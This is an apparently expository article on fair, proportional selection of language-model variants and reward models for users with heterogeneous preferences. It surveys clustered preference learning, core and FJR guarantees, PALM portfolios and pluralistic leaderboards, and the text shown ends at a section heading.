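Even if nobody wants the variant, the model's estimate of the share who do is 35%. With five variants the Hare quota is 20%, so every unchosen candidate would appear to have a blocking coalition. With a single variant and a majority quota, the errors don't change the result, because the estimated share exceeds one half exactly when the true share does.

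A provider that knows the error rate can correct for it. If the model's estimate is 44%, the true share is (0.44 − 0.35)/0.3, or 30%. But this assumes that errors are equally likely for all users. The hard triplets show how that can fail, since an embedding that confuses wording with opinion will misplace a whole group of users who write alike. For the exact core, the provider can skip the model at this stage and have a random sample of users compare the disputed variant with their current one and say which they prefer.

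## Variants trained on the feedback of the users who share them

Instead of choosing from an existing list of variants, a provider can sort its users into k groups, train one reward model on each group's pooled feedback, and fine-tune a policy with each reward model. A user's loss then depends on who else is in the group, because the other members' feedback also shapes the variant. A newcomer can make a group's variant worse for everyone already there, which never happens when the variants are fixed in advance.

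### How clustered preference learning works

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proposed this approach because fine-tuning a language model for each person may be impractical. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of tuning a policy with a learned reward model.) Their method looks for the k reward models that maximize

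average over users i of the highest log-likelihood of i's choices under any of the k models.

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a reward model assigns to the choices a user made. It is never above 0, and a value closer to 0 means a better fit.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe a simple way to search for the groups and the reward models together:

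1. Start with k reward models.
2. Assign each user to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable.
3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the users assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.

If the retraining finds the best fit each time, neither step can lower the total log-likelihood. The procedure can still settle on a grouping that isn't the best. Adding a new user doesn't require retraining, since a few of their choices are enough to tell which existing model suits them.

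Chakraborty and colleagues tested the procedure on 60 users simulated by GPT-4, half with one set of preferences and half with another. With k = 2, every user was in the right group after the fourth round. The same paper reports how well a single reward model shared by two groups predicted each group's choices. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was twice as large, it predicted 72.8% of the first group's choices and 48.8% of the second's. At ten to one, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

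Real people are harder to sort into groups. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) trained GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small language model, on 21 annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts, while learning 16 numbers to describe each annotator. They used these numbers to split the annotators into two groups and trained a reward model for each. The pooled model correctly predicted 52.1% of held-out choices, and the two group models correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7%.

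All three results are so close to what guessing would give that a gain of about one point is weak evidence about clustering. The paper doesn't give the pooled model's accuracy for each group, so one group may have been easier to predict. Cai and colleagues' shared model reached 67.8% on summaries of Reddit posts, which suggests that a test with a stronger model would be more informative.

Park and colleagues bound the total reward that users lose compared with having a policy made for each of them. Increasing the number of groups, k, raises one part of the bound because each reward model has less feedback to learn from. It can also lower another part, which depends on how much a user's choices differ from the group's.

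### What pooling does to people who disagree

If a group contains people with different tastes, its reward model doesn't simply learn their average reward. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that even if each type of user follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the mixture of their choices generally doesn't. Their example has three equally common types of reader, with these rewards for summaries of different lengths:

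| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones average 1. But a randomly chosen reader picks a medium summary over a short one 50.3% of the time, and over a long one just as often. A reward model trained on the pooled choices therefore ranks medium summaries first, though only type C readers like them best, and only slightly. Separating types A and B would give each group a model that favors the length it strongly prefers.

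To do this, the provider has to know which choices came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues show that anonymous comparisons don't even reveal the average reward.

### Why the likelihood can favor merging two large groups

The procedure can still put two large groups together when it has three models. Suppose twelve users each make 100 choices between a short and a long response. Two users choose the short one 5% of the time, two choose it 25% of the time, four 45% and four 55%. The provider can train three reward models, so a group of four users meets the quota.

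| Who shares a model | What the three models predict | Log-likelihood lost |
|---|---|---|
| the users at 45% and 55% | 5%, 25%, 50% | 4.0 |
| the users at 5% and 25% | 15%, 45%, 55% | 16.9 |

The last column compares each division with four separate models. Maximizing the likelihood selects the first division, so eight users get a model with no preference about length, while the other four share two models. The four users at 45% meet the quota, and a model trained only on their feedback would fit all of them better. The same is true of the four users at 55%.

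This is the same preference for distant users that k-means has, and for nearly the same reason. If a user chooses the short response with probability p and the model predicts q, the log-likelihood lost per choice is roughly

(p − q)² / (2p(1 − p))

when p and q are close, so misfits are squared here too.

The division that merges the scattered users is also stable under the reassignment procedure, because every user already has the best-fitting of the three models. Whether the provider ends up with a proportional division can therefore depend on the starting models.

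### The core when companions matter

Caragiannis and colleagues adapt the core to this setting. A division into k groups is in the α-core if no set S of at least n/k users could form a new group in which

α · loss(i, S) < loss(i, i's present group) for every user i in S.

A new group would train its own variant, so the definition doesn't include candidate variants. A user's maximum loss is their distance to the farthest member of the group. Their average loss is their mean distance to all members, including themselves at distance 0.

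Average loss is closer to what happens when a provider pools feedback. Park and colleagues' analysis supplies a suitable distance between users, which they call label discrepancy. It is the largest gap, over all the reward functions the provider might learn, between the average log-likelihood of one user's choices and that of the other's. This distance obeys the triangle inequality. If all users supply equally many comparisons, a user's discrepancy from the pooled feedback is at most their average discrepancy from the group's members. A low average loss therefore means that the pooled feedback resembles the user's own.

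If losses could be any numbers, no finite α would be enough. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee have to form two groups, so two people meet the quota. Ana most wants to be with Ben, Ben with Cal, and Cal with Ana. Each of these three has a loss of 0 with their favorite, 1 with the other, and infinity with Dee or in a group of three. If Ben and Cal are together, Ana is left with Dee. Cal then leaves Ben for Ana, which cuts Cal's loss from 1 to 0 and Ana's from infinity to 1. Ben is now with Dee, so Ana leaves Cal for Ben. The cycle never ends, and every move improves the losses of the two people who pair up by an infinite factor.

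### A factor of 2 for maximum loss

Distances rule out such extreme cases. Caragiannis and colleagues use a version of Greedy Capture that grows balls around users instead of candidates. When a ball holds n/k unassigned users, those users form a group and the ball stops growing. Any users left at the end form the last group.

For maximum loss, the result is always in the 2-core. Take any set S that meets the quota, and let i be the first member of S to join a group, when the balls have radius R. Everyone in i's group is within R of the ball's center, so i's loss is at most 2R. If all of S were less than R away from i, the ball around i would have formed a group earlier. So i would have a loss of at least R in S, and switching to S can't reduce i's loss by more than a factor of 2.

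Caragiannis and colleagues found that an exact core division always exists on a line under maximum loss, but they couldn't tell whether one always exists in general. *The Core in Max-Loss Non-Centroid Clustering Can Be Empty* (Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues, 2025) proves that it doesn't. In an instance with nine users and three groups, every division lets some coalition improve by a factor of at least 2^(1/5), or about 1.149. In a similar instance in the plane, the factor is about 1.138.

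The fifth root comes from a cycle of five possible groups, each of which meets the quota. Any two consecutive groups share at least one user, who can cut their loss by a factor of 2^(1/5) by moving to the next. In one of the groups, a user sits halfway between users who are 2 apart, so their loss is 1 while everyone else's is 2. The construction spreads this factor of 2 evenly over the five steps. A ninth user, very far from everyone, prevents the provider from using all three groups for the other eight. As of June 2026, Cookson and colleagues still listed 2^(1/5) and 2 as the best known bounds.

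### Weaker bounds for average loss

The same algorithm has a much weaker guarantee for average loss. The set S must still contain someone at least R away from i, but it may contain only one. If everyone else in S is right next to i, the average is only R divided by the size of S. The guaranteed factor is therefore 2⌈n/k⌉ − 3, where ⌈n/k⌉ is n/k rounded up. With 1,000 users and five groups, the factor is 397.

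The worst known instance requires a factor of about 1.366, far below that bound, and Caragiannis and colleagues leave open whether some constant always works. They do prove that if a coalition needs δ > 1 times the quota, Greedy Capture guarantees a factor of 2δ/(δ − 1), which is 4 when δ = 2.

### Full justified representation

The other way around the problem is to count fewer complaints. Full justified representation (FJR), which Caragiannis and colleagues borrow from approval voting, compares the worst-off member of the new group with the best-off member before the change. A set S that meets the quota violates α-FJR only if

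α · (largest loss of any member in S) < smallest present loss of any member of S.

Every such violation also violates the α-core, so FJR is weaker. For example, Cal's wish to leave Ben for Ana no longer counts as a violation, because Ana would have a loss of 1 in the new pair, which is no lower than Cal's current loss. But merging the users at 45% with those at 55% still violates FJR. If distance is the difference between their percentages, each user has a maximum loss of 10 in the merged group, and either group of four could reduce this to 0 by leaving.

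An exact FJR division always exists, even for arbitrary losses. To find one, the provider picks the set whose worst-off member has the lowest loss among all sets that meet the quota. It makes this set a group and repeats the process with the remaining users. If too few remain to meet the quota, they form a smaller last group. This works because if S is any set that meets the quota, and i is its first member to get a group, then all of S was still available when i's group was chosen. So i's loss is no higher than the loss the worst-off member of S would have in S, which means S has no valid complaint.

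Finding the best set is NP-hard even for maximum or average loss. Greedy Capture is a fast substitute that always produces a division satisfying both 2-FJR for maximum loss and 4-FJR for average loss. With a fixed list of variants, where only the nearest variant matters, Greedy Capture satisfies FJR exactly.

FJR is also easier to audit than the core in this setting. The audit finds a tight set of users that meets the quota, compares the two sides of the inequality, and removes the member with the lowest current loss. It repeats this until too few users remain to meet the quota. The largest ratio it finds is within a factor of 2 of the true violation for maximum loss, and within a factor of 4 for average loss.

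### When the starting variant matters too

Some users may care about both a ready-made variant and the people who share it. For example, a provider could give each group an existing persona and keep adapting it to the group's feedback. The persona's fit would matter most at first, and the other members' wishes would matter most later. Cookson and colleagues model such cases in *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering* by summing a user's distance from the group's center and their distance from the farthest other member. The two distances may measure different things, as when students care about both their project topic and their teammates.

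The two versions of Greedy Capture differ in three ways:

| | Only the center matters | Only companions matter |
|---|---|---|
| Balls grow around | candidates | users |
| After forming a group, a ball | keeps growing | stops |
| At the end, users | switch to the nearest center | stay where they are |

Adding a user to a group doesn't affect the other members if their loss depends only on the group's center, but it can raise everyone's loss if loss depends on the other members. Cookson and colleagues show that no clustering can satisfy the cores for both kinds of loss, even approximately. Suppose users a and b are 1 apart and user c is 100 from each of them. Users d, e and f are arranged the same way extremely far away, with e and f as the close pair. The provider may form three groups and put each group's center at any user's position.

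If only companions matter, a and b need to be together, and so do e and f, because otherwise one of these pairs could cut both members' losses by a factor of at least 100. This leaves c and d as the third group, although they are extremely far apart. Now suppose that only centers matter. The center for c and d is far from one of them, say d, and one of e and f, say f, is 1 away from their group's center. Users d and f could then form a group centered at f, which would cut d's distance enormously and f's to 0. Moving d into the group with e and f would prevent this, but it would raise e and f's maximum distance to a companion from 1 to 100. Since 100 could be replaced by any number, no finite factors work for both cores at once.

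Adding the two losses together avoids this conflict, because a gain in one part can then make up for a loss in the other. Cookson and colleagues' algorithm for the sum has two phases:

1. Choose a set of at least n/k unassigned users, and a center, so that the largest loss of any member is as low as possible. Make the set a group and record this largest loss as r. Repeat with the remaining users.
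2. Let each user move to another group if this improves the loss the algorithm can guarantee them, and if no original member of that group would have a loss above 1.5 · r because of the newcomer.

These rules ensure that nobody ends up with a loss above 1.5 times the r of their first group. The result is always in the 3-core. To prove this, suppose every member of a set S could improve by more than a factor of 3. Let i be the first of them to get a group, with recorded loss r. Since i's final loss is at most 1.5r, i's loss in S would be below 0.5r. Now let j be the member with the largest loss in S. That loss is at least r, or the algorithm would have chosen S first. There are three possibilities:

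- If j started in i's group, j's final loss is at most 1.5r, so j can't improve by more than a factor of 1.5.
- If j had the chance to join i's group, the triangle inequality limits j's final loss to 2r more than j's loss in S. That is at most three times j's loss in S.
- If the rules kept j out of i's group, j must be more than 0.5r away from i. But then i's loss in S would also be above 0.5r.

The first phase is NP-hard, and replacing it with a fast approximation raises the factor to 3 + 2√3, or about 6.46.

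| What determines a user's loss | Core: worst known instance | Core: always possible | FJR in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| average distance to companions | 1.366 | 2⌈n/k⌉ − 3 | 4 |
| maximum distance to companions | 1.149 | 2 | 2 |
| distance to center plus maximum distance to companions | 2.1508 | 3 | 4 |

The 2.1508 in the last row is the lower bound for fixed lists, which also applies here because the distances between companions can all be 0. Exact FJR is possible in all three cases. If both parts of the loss use the same distance, FJR avoids the conflict between the triples. Cookson and colleagues form groups by growing balls around users, then give each group the candidate nearest the middle of its ball. This guarantees 5-FJR if only centers matter and 2-FJR if only companions do, so the provider doesn't need to know how users weigh the two.

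A provider might also want groups of equal size, so that every reward model gets the same amount of feedback. But if companions have a share λ of the weight in a user's loss and the center has the rest, some instances have no equal division with a factor below 1/√λ, which is 5 for λ = 0.04.

### What a test on reward models would involve

None of these papers applies the core or FJR to training reward models. The papers on clustered feedback report likelihood, reward or accuracy, and the fairness papers report tests of their algorithms on the flower, patient and census data described earlier.

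A test would need many comparisons from each person. The Reddit data that Shashidhar and colleagues prepared would be a good start, with 78,500 training comparisons from 40 annotators. Researchers could hold back some of each annotator's choices, form two groups by clustered preference learning, and train a reward model for each group. They could then do the same with two groups formed by Greedy Capture, using discrepancy as the distance. An annotator's loss would be how badly their group's model predicts their held-back choices.

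Searching for coalitions is harder. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 annotators out of 40, too many to train a reward model for each. The researchers could instead use the FJR audit to pick at most 40 sets. For each set, they would train a new reward model on the members' feedback and check whether it predicts every member's held-back choices better than that member's current model does.

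Training these models is necessary because distances between users don't account for the value of having more data. In the example with twelve users, the four at 45% would do better with their own model if everyone supplied 100 comparisons. With ten comparisons each, their own model would lose about 0.0125 in log-likelihood per choice through sampling error, while the model they share with the users at 55% would lose about 0.0113, including the loss from mixing tastes. They would do slightly better to keep the shared model, even though they still form a blocking coalition when judged by distances.

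Noise would also hide real complaints. If 20 annotators would all gain, and the test detected each gain with 90% probability, it would detect all 20 only about 12% of the time, assuming independent errors. Researchers could repeat the test with different held-back choices, and compare the nominated sets with random sets of the same size to see how large a gain chance produces. Even a confirmed coalition would show only that a new reward model predicts its members' choices better. To learn whether the members would be better served, researchers would have to fine-tune a policy with that reward model and let the members compare its responses with those they get now.

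## Choosing among candidate policies and existing models

A provider may already have finished models, or be able to produce a policy for any mixture of rewards on request, so it doesn't always have to train variants on feedback from the groups that will use them. Two approaches published in 2026 choose a small set of these policies or models. PALM covers every weighting of a few reward functions, while pluralistic leaderboards limit how many users can prefer the same omitted model.

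### Covering every weighting of the rewards

In the setting of Kim and colleagues, a user is a list of d weights, one for each reward function. A policy's score for that user is the weighted sum of its average rewards, minus an optional penalty for moving away from the original model. Their algorithm, PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs), finds a set of policies such that, for every possible weighting w, some policy π in the set satisfies

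score of π at w ≥ (1 − ε) · best possible score at w − δ.

The provider sets the tolerances ε and δ, and PALM works out how many policies they require.

Since there are infinitely many weightings, PALM starts with a finite grid. An evenly spaced grid is too coarse near the edges. With steps of 0.1, a user at (0.95, 0.05) may be matched to (0.9, 0.1), which doubles the second weight. Purely proportional steps avoid this but need more and more points as a weight approaches zero. PALM's hybrid grid therefore uses proportional steps down to a smallest positive value α, and then zero. For two rewards, it sets the larger weight to 1 and the smaller one to 0, α, α(1 + μ), α(1 + μ)² and so on up to 1, then rescales both to sum to 1. With α = 0.2 and μ = 0.4, the smaller weight has seven possible values before rescaling. Either reward can have the larger weight, so the grid has 13 weightings, counting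 the equal one once.

The grid is enough because scores are linear in the weights. If moving from a user's weighting to the nearest grid point changes each policy's score by at most ξ, then the best policy for that grid point is at most 2ξ worse for the user than the user's own best policy.

Training a policy for every grid point would be wasteful, so the second stage, lazy search, trains one only when the existing policies might not be good enough. PALM checks this using an upper limit on the best possible score at a weighting where it hasn't trained a policy. Suppose the best possible scores are 0.8 at (1, 0) and 0.6 at (0, 1). A policy's score at (0.5, 0.5) is the average of its scores at those two points, so no policy can score above 0.7 there. If an existing policy scores 0.68 there, it achieves at least 97% of the best possible score, and PALM can skip that weighting. If the existing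 policies might not be good enough at some weightings, PALM trains next at the one where the shortfall could be largest.

In the last stage, PALM prunes the result by repeatedly keeping the policy that is good enough for the most uncovered grid points, until every grid point is covered.

### The size bound and the sizes used in practice

Kim and colleagues prove that the final set has at most

d · (2 + (6/μ) · ln(1/α))^(d−1)

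policies. Without the penalty term, the tolerances are then at most ε = 2μ and δ = 3dα times the largest total reward any policy can achieve.

For two rewards (d = 2), the bound is 2 · (2 + (6/μ) · ln(1/α)), which gives 556 policies when μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01. Every user would have at least one policy among them that achieves at least 80% of their best possible score, minus 6% of the largest total reward. With four rewards and the same settings, the bound is about 86 million policies.

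Three to six policies were enough in the experiments, but the settings were too loose for the theorem to guarantee anything. In the smallest experiment, which used the grid of 13 weightings, the guaranteed score was at most 20% of the best score minus 80% of the largest total reward, which is negative. The evidence that such small sets are enough therefore comes from the measured results.

### What the experiments measured

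Kim and colleagues ran four tests with small or older models. In two of them, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In the other two, they blended the outputs of existing 7-billion-parameter models, each trained for one reward, while the text was being generated. For comparison, they used sets of the same size built from evenly spaced or random weightings. The table gives the largest percentage of the achievable score that any test weighting lost, for the largest set in each test:

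| Rewards | Policies obtained | Policies kept | PALM | Evenly spaced | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brevity and helpfulness, on school mathematics | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| helpfulness and harmlessness | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 53% |
| helpfulness, harmlessness and humor | 14 | 6 | below 0.01% | 1.0% | 26% |
| four of 19 quality measures, including coherence and safety | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 41% |

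In the last test, the grid had 14,911 weightings, so lazy search avoided 99.9% of the training runs.

The comparison somewhat favors PALM, which could choose from more policies than it kept, while the other methods produced only the policies they kept. A fairer comparison gives an evenly spaced grid the same search and pruning. In the test with humor, with three policies, the grid then lost up to 5.7% and PALM lost up to 3.5%. Replacing the pruning with k-center clustering raised PALM's maximum loss to 30.4%, although the two methods did about equally well with four policies.

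Even spacing can waste a place on a policy that behaves much like another, because equal distances between weightings don't imply equal differences in behavior. In one example from the second test, the policies at (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) were asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, and they gave nearly the same answer, that it is not wrong. PALM's third policy, at about (0.70, 0.30), answered that people generally consider it wrong.

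None of these tests involved users. Each task used between 20 and 200 test weightings, mostly drawn at random, and reward models did the scoring.

### Coverage does not count users

For a fixed k, minimizing the largest loss over all weightings is the k-center objective, with lost score in place of distance. In the running example, coverage therefore selects {0, 20, 102}, no matter how many users have to share variant 102. It would also reserve a variant for a position with no users.

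Coverage has an advantage when the provider can offer as many policies as the tolerances require. Every user then has a nearly optimal policy, including users with rare wishes who are too few to meet a quota. Since no individual can gain much from a different policy, no coalition can either. The conflict with proportionality arises when k is fixed in advance and the provider has to loosen the tolerances to fit.

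*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) proposes a version that does take the number of users into account. A portfolio must serve at least a fraction ν of the users with an error of at most λ, and may ignore the rest. In the running example, the smallest possible λ with three variants and ν = 1 is 2. If the provider may ignore two of the twelve users, the portfolio {0, 100, 104} reduces λ to 0, and it is in the core.

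But counting alone doesn't make a selection proportional. With ν = 2/3, variants 100 and 104 satisfy the condition by themselves, and the scattered third of the users has no claim to the remaining place. A provider can prevent this by setting ν above 1 − 1/k. Fewer than 1/k of the users can then be ignored, too few to meet the quota, so every group that meets it includes at least one user with an error of at most λ.

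### Local stability

Leaderboards rank existing models by popularity. On LMArena, the best-known one, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. The site fits the Bradley–Terry formula to all the votes to give each model a single score. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) instead require the top k models to represent users with different tastes.

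They use an approximate version of local stability, Aziz and colleagues' form of the core for ranked ballots. A set W of k models is γ-approximately locally stable if, for every model a outside W,

share of users who prefer a to every model in W ≤ γ/k.

The smallest γ for which this holds is the set's stability ratio, and a ratio of at most 1 means the set is locally stable. A share of exactly 1/k is allowed, even though it meets the Hare quota. The set {0, 20, 102} therefore just passes in the running example, and would fail with one more user at 100.

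The α-core keeps the group size fixed and disregards small improvements. Approximate local stability counts every improvement but allows larger groups to go unsatisfied. It also needs only rankings, not distances.

### Two populations with the same votes

Haghtalab and colleagues show with six models, a to f, why vote totals are not enough. In the first population, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The second population consists of ten equal groups with these rankings:

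| Group | Ranking | Group | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b c f d e | 6 | a d e f c b |
| 2 | c b d f e a | 7 | a d e f b c |
| 3 | c d a f b e | 8 | b c e f a d |
| 4 | a e b f d c | 9 | b c e f d a |
| 5 | b e d f a c | 10 | a c d f e b |

In both populations, 60% of users prefer the alphabetically earlier model in every pair, so Bradley–Terry ranks the models from a to f. In the first population, 40% of users prefer each of d, e and f to all of the top three. That is more than a third, so {a, b, c} is not locally stable. In the second, the top three are ideal because everyone's favorite is a, b or c.

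No method that uses only the totals can distinguish the two populations. Such a method could choose {a, b, f}, which is locally stable in both, but a fifth of the second population would then lose its favorite, c. To distinguish the populations, the leaderboard has to collect answers to several questions from the same person. In both populations, 40% prefer f to a. In the first, the same people also prefer f to b and to c, while in the second nobody prefers f to all three.

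### Iterated rounding

To find a stable set, Haghtalab and colleagues adapt an algorithm called iterated rounding, from *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (2019). It uses stable lotteries, which are random choices among sets of models. In a stable lottery over sets of size s, a randomly chosen user prefers any given model to everything in a randomly drawn set with a probability of at most 1/s. Such lotteries always exist, but the provider needs one definite set. The algorithm therefore builds it in rounds:

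1. Find a stable lottery for the users who are not yet satisfied, over sets of about k/2 models in the first round, k/4 in the second, and so on.
2. Count a user as satisfied with a set if its best model for them is at least as good as the best in a quarter or more of the sets drawn from the lottery.
3. Add the set from the lottery that satisfies the most users. At least one leaves no more than a quarter unsatisfied.
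4. Set the satisfied users aside and repeat.

Ignoring sampling errors, the first round can leave at most 8/k of users who are satisfied by this standard but prefer the same omitted model a. Each of them prefers a to at least a quarter of the drawn sets. The lottery allows this to happen with a total probability of at most 2/k, so they can make up at most four times that share. The second round has half as many places, which doubles the limit, but at most a quarter as many users. It therefore contributes at most 4/k, the third 2/k, and so on, for a total of

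8/k + 4/k + 2/k + … = 16/k.

Haghtalab and colleagues estimate the lotteries and levels of satisfaction from samples, which raises the factor to 18.97 when they allow an error of 0.01 in each estimate. The number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to k. In a sample run with 20 models and k = 5, the algorithm used 18,540 simulated users, who made a median of 38 comparisons and a maximum of 98. Efficient sorting could rank all 20 models with at most 62 comparisons per user, so the algorithm only modestly reduces the number of comparisons for a short list.

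A leaderboard also has to work for every k, because readers may stop at the top three or the top ten. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore find sets of size 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and list the new models from each in turn. This makes the guaranteed factor four times larger. They also tried adding one model per round, which has no comparable guarantee but did slightly better in their simulation.

### The LMArena simulation

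Haghtalab and colleagues could not run the algorithm on recorded votes, because it chooses each question based on earlier answers. Instead, they took 20 models and the 20 largest categories of prompts from an LMArena dataset. They ranked the models within each category by real users' average preferences, then simulated individual users whose rankings varied randomly around those 20 rankings.

With little random variation, the standard Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability at k = 4 and k = 5. With moderate variation it did so only at k = 5, and with a lot of variation it never did. Both new methods were stable at every k.

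The published rankings suggest why the violations occurred at k = 4 and k = 5. Two categories that make up 30% of the simulated users rank gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 first, but the standard ranking puts it sixth, so these users don't get their model until k = 6. Because 30% is more than a quarter but less than a third, they have a valid complaint at k = 4 and k = 5 but not at k = 3.

The example also shows a weakness of rankings, which don't record how much people prefer one model to another. The top model on the standard list, gemini-2.5-pro, is a later release of the one these users miss and the second choice in the larger of the two categories, so the complaint may concern a difference that people would barely notice. The α-core would disregard such a small improvement, but only if the provider could measure it.

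Real users may also be less consistent than simulated ones. The algorithm assumes that a person who prefers x to y always does, but the same person may want one model for code and another for writing letters.

### The best known guarantees from full rankings

A factor of 16 is no use to a provider that wants only a few models. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) points out that it guarantees nothing for sets of up to 16, because 16/k is then at least 1. That paper lowered the factor to 9.82. Song, Nguyen and Lin (2026) proved the best current factor, about 4.91, for complete rankings. *Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs* (Colinot and Newman, 2026) gives a new proof of the same factor, building on an argument that GPT-Astra, an OpenAI model, found for a related problem.

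For small k, Song, Nguyen and Lin have a better bound. There is always a set of k models such that the share of users who prefer any one omitted model is at most

1 − (k − 1)/k^(k/(k−1)).

| k | Share of users, at most | Share allowed by exact local stability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 46.5% | 20% |
| 10 | 30.3% | 10% |
| 20 | 18.9% | 5% |

Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026) give a short proof in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*. They use a fixed-point theorem to show that, for any number t between 0 and 1, there is a lottery over single models such that, for any model a, at most a share 1 − t of users prefer a to more than a fraction t of the lottery's draws.

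Now draw k models from it. For any given user, each draw has a chance of at least 1 − t of landing in the top part of their ranking, meaning the part that holds the best 1 − t of the lottery's probability. All k draws miss it with a probability of at most tᵏ. Some set of k models therefore misses the top part for at most a share tᵏ of users. Anyone else who prefers a to the whole set must prefer it to more than a fraction t of the draws, and at most 1 − t of users do. Together, the two groups make up at most

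1 − t + tᵏ.

For k = 5, this reaches its minimum of 46.5% at t ≈ 0.67, so no omitted model can beat all five with a majority.

These bounds are hard to compare with the α-core because they relax different things. With five variants and full rankings, the Expanding Approvals Rule guarantees that no fifth of the users could all cut their distances by more than a factor of 4.24. The new theorem gives a fifth of the users no such guarantee, but it ensures that fewer than half of users prefer the same omitted variant, even if preferences don't behave like distances. If preferences do behave like distances, *Two Observations on Metric Distortion and Condorcet Winning Sets* (2026) shows that the users' total distance to the five models is at most 2.74 times their total distance to the best single model. That result is weak because it compares five models with one.

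### New rankings and multiple responses

Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, construct k new rankings from those of n users instead of selecting models. A provider could use each one as the target for a reward model. They show that two kinds of proportionality are always possible:

- If t quotas of users rank a response among their top ℓ, so do at least t of the k new rankings.
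- If t quotas of users rank the same set of responses above all others, so do at least t of the new rankings.

A third kind would require the same for every comparison between two responses, but for any k of at least 2, this is sometimes impossible. Halpern and colleagues remark that proportional clustering could in principle be applied to distances between rankings, but don't develop the idea.

A provider could also use one policy and show several responses to each prompt. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, prove that some policy can be sampled k times so that a random user likes at least one of the responses as much as any rival response with a probability of at least k/(k + 1). No method can do better in general. With five responses, a rival wins at most a sixth of the time, compared with the 46.5% for five fixed models. The difference comes from drawing new responses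 each time, which averages out unlucky draws, whereas a provider that offers five personas chooses them only once. Cai and Zheng's result is theoretical, and it requires users to read several answers or a model to pick one for them.

### A procedure for a provider

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used the core, Greedy Capture or SEAR to select language-model policies for real users. The parts of a procedure exist, but researchers have tested them separately and to different degrees:

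| Step | Tested on real people? |
|---|---|
| Build candidates | No. Kim and colleagues used reward models and artificial weightings. |
| Estimate distances or rankings | Yes, against people's recorded choices and ratings. |
| Select | Only on data such as patient and census records, where distance doesn't measure dissatisfaction, and on simulated leaderboard users. |
| Audit | Only on the same kinds of data. |
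| Route users | Partly. Companies offer menus of personas, and researchers have predicted recorded choices. |

Suppose a provider wants three variants and can afford to train twelve candidates, about as many as PALM trained for its largest grid. The provider could run PALM's search without the pruning step, which doesn't account for the number of users. In the running example, pruning with a tolerance of 2 could discard variants 100 and 104. The provider should also add some candidates that differ in ways its reward functions don't measure, and exclude any that fail safety tests.

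The next step is to find out what users want. Current reward models make too many errors for a quota of a third, so it is safer to have users compare the candidates directly. A user who answers consistently can rank twelve candidates with at most 30 comparisons. Each comparison should cover several prompts typical of that user's work.

There are only 220 ways to choose three candidates from twelve, so the provider can check every selection by counting users' preferences. It discards any selection where a third or more of the users prefer the same unchosen candidate to all three chosen ones. It picks from the rest by a second criterion, such as how far down their rankings users have to go to find a chosen variant. If no selections remain, it can take the one where the largest share of users preferring the same unchosen candidate is smallest. In the sample, that share is at most 61.5%. A provider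 that trusts its distance estimates could instead compare violation factors, and would always find a selection with a factor of at most 2.414.

The same Hoeffding calculation as before shows that about 5,100 randomly chosen users are enough to measure these shares for all 220 selections, with 95% confidence, for groups at least 10% larger than the quota. This requires up to 150,000 comparisons, slightly more than the roughly 140,000 in the LMArena dataset.

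After launch, the provider should audit the selection with a new sample of users, because inconsistent answers may have influenced the first result and tastes can change. About 2,650 users are enough because the selection is already fixed. Each user compares their current variant with the nine unchosen ones, which makes about 24,000 comparisons.

Finally, all the guarantees assume that each user gets whichever of the selected variants suits them best. A menu achieves this only if users try the options, and an automatic router only if it predicts well. Mistakes can cancel the benefit of a proportional selection. With variants {10, 100, 104}, a user at 100 who is sent to variant 104 has a loss of 4, compared with 2 if everyone nearby shared variant 102. Separate variants are therefore better for these users, on average, only if the router makes this mistake less than half the time. If it sends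 them to variant 10 instead, the mistake must happen less than about 2% of the time.

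## Choosing simulated people to speak for a population

A provider can also serve people who disagree by having one model set out their different views. Milli, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice*, propose a way of doing this called simulation-augmented generation, or SAGE. It is for questions about what people should do or think, which have no correct answer to check against. On such questions, they argue, the main danger is that a model steers users toward a conclusion when it could help them form their own. For each prompt, the model would

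1. pick a reference population, which the user can change,
2. ask simulations of individuals in that population for their opinions, and
3. combine these opinions in one response, showing whom it consulted and how representative they are.

If a user asks about mandatory military service, for example, some simulated citizens might mention defense preparedness, and others might mention what conscripts would have to give up.

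Each simulation is a language model that has information about one real person. Querying a thousand of them for every prompt would be slow and expensive, and their answers would take up too much of the main model's context window. Kraiczy and colleagues therefore study how to choose a few of them, such as ten out of a thousand, and leave the question of how to combine their answers for future work. They treat the choice as a clustering problem in which every person is both a user and a candidate. They make a new selection for each prompt, because people who agree about military service may disagree about pensions.

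### Proportionality in terms of reward

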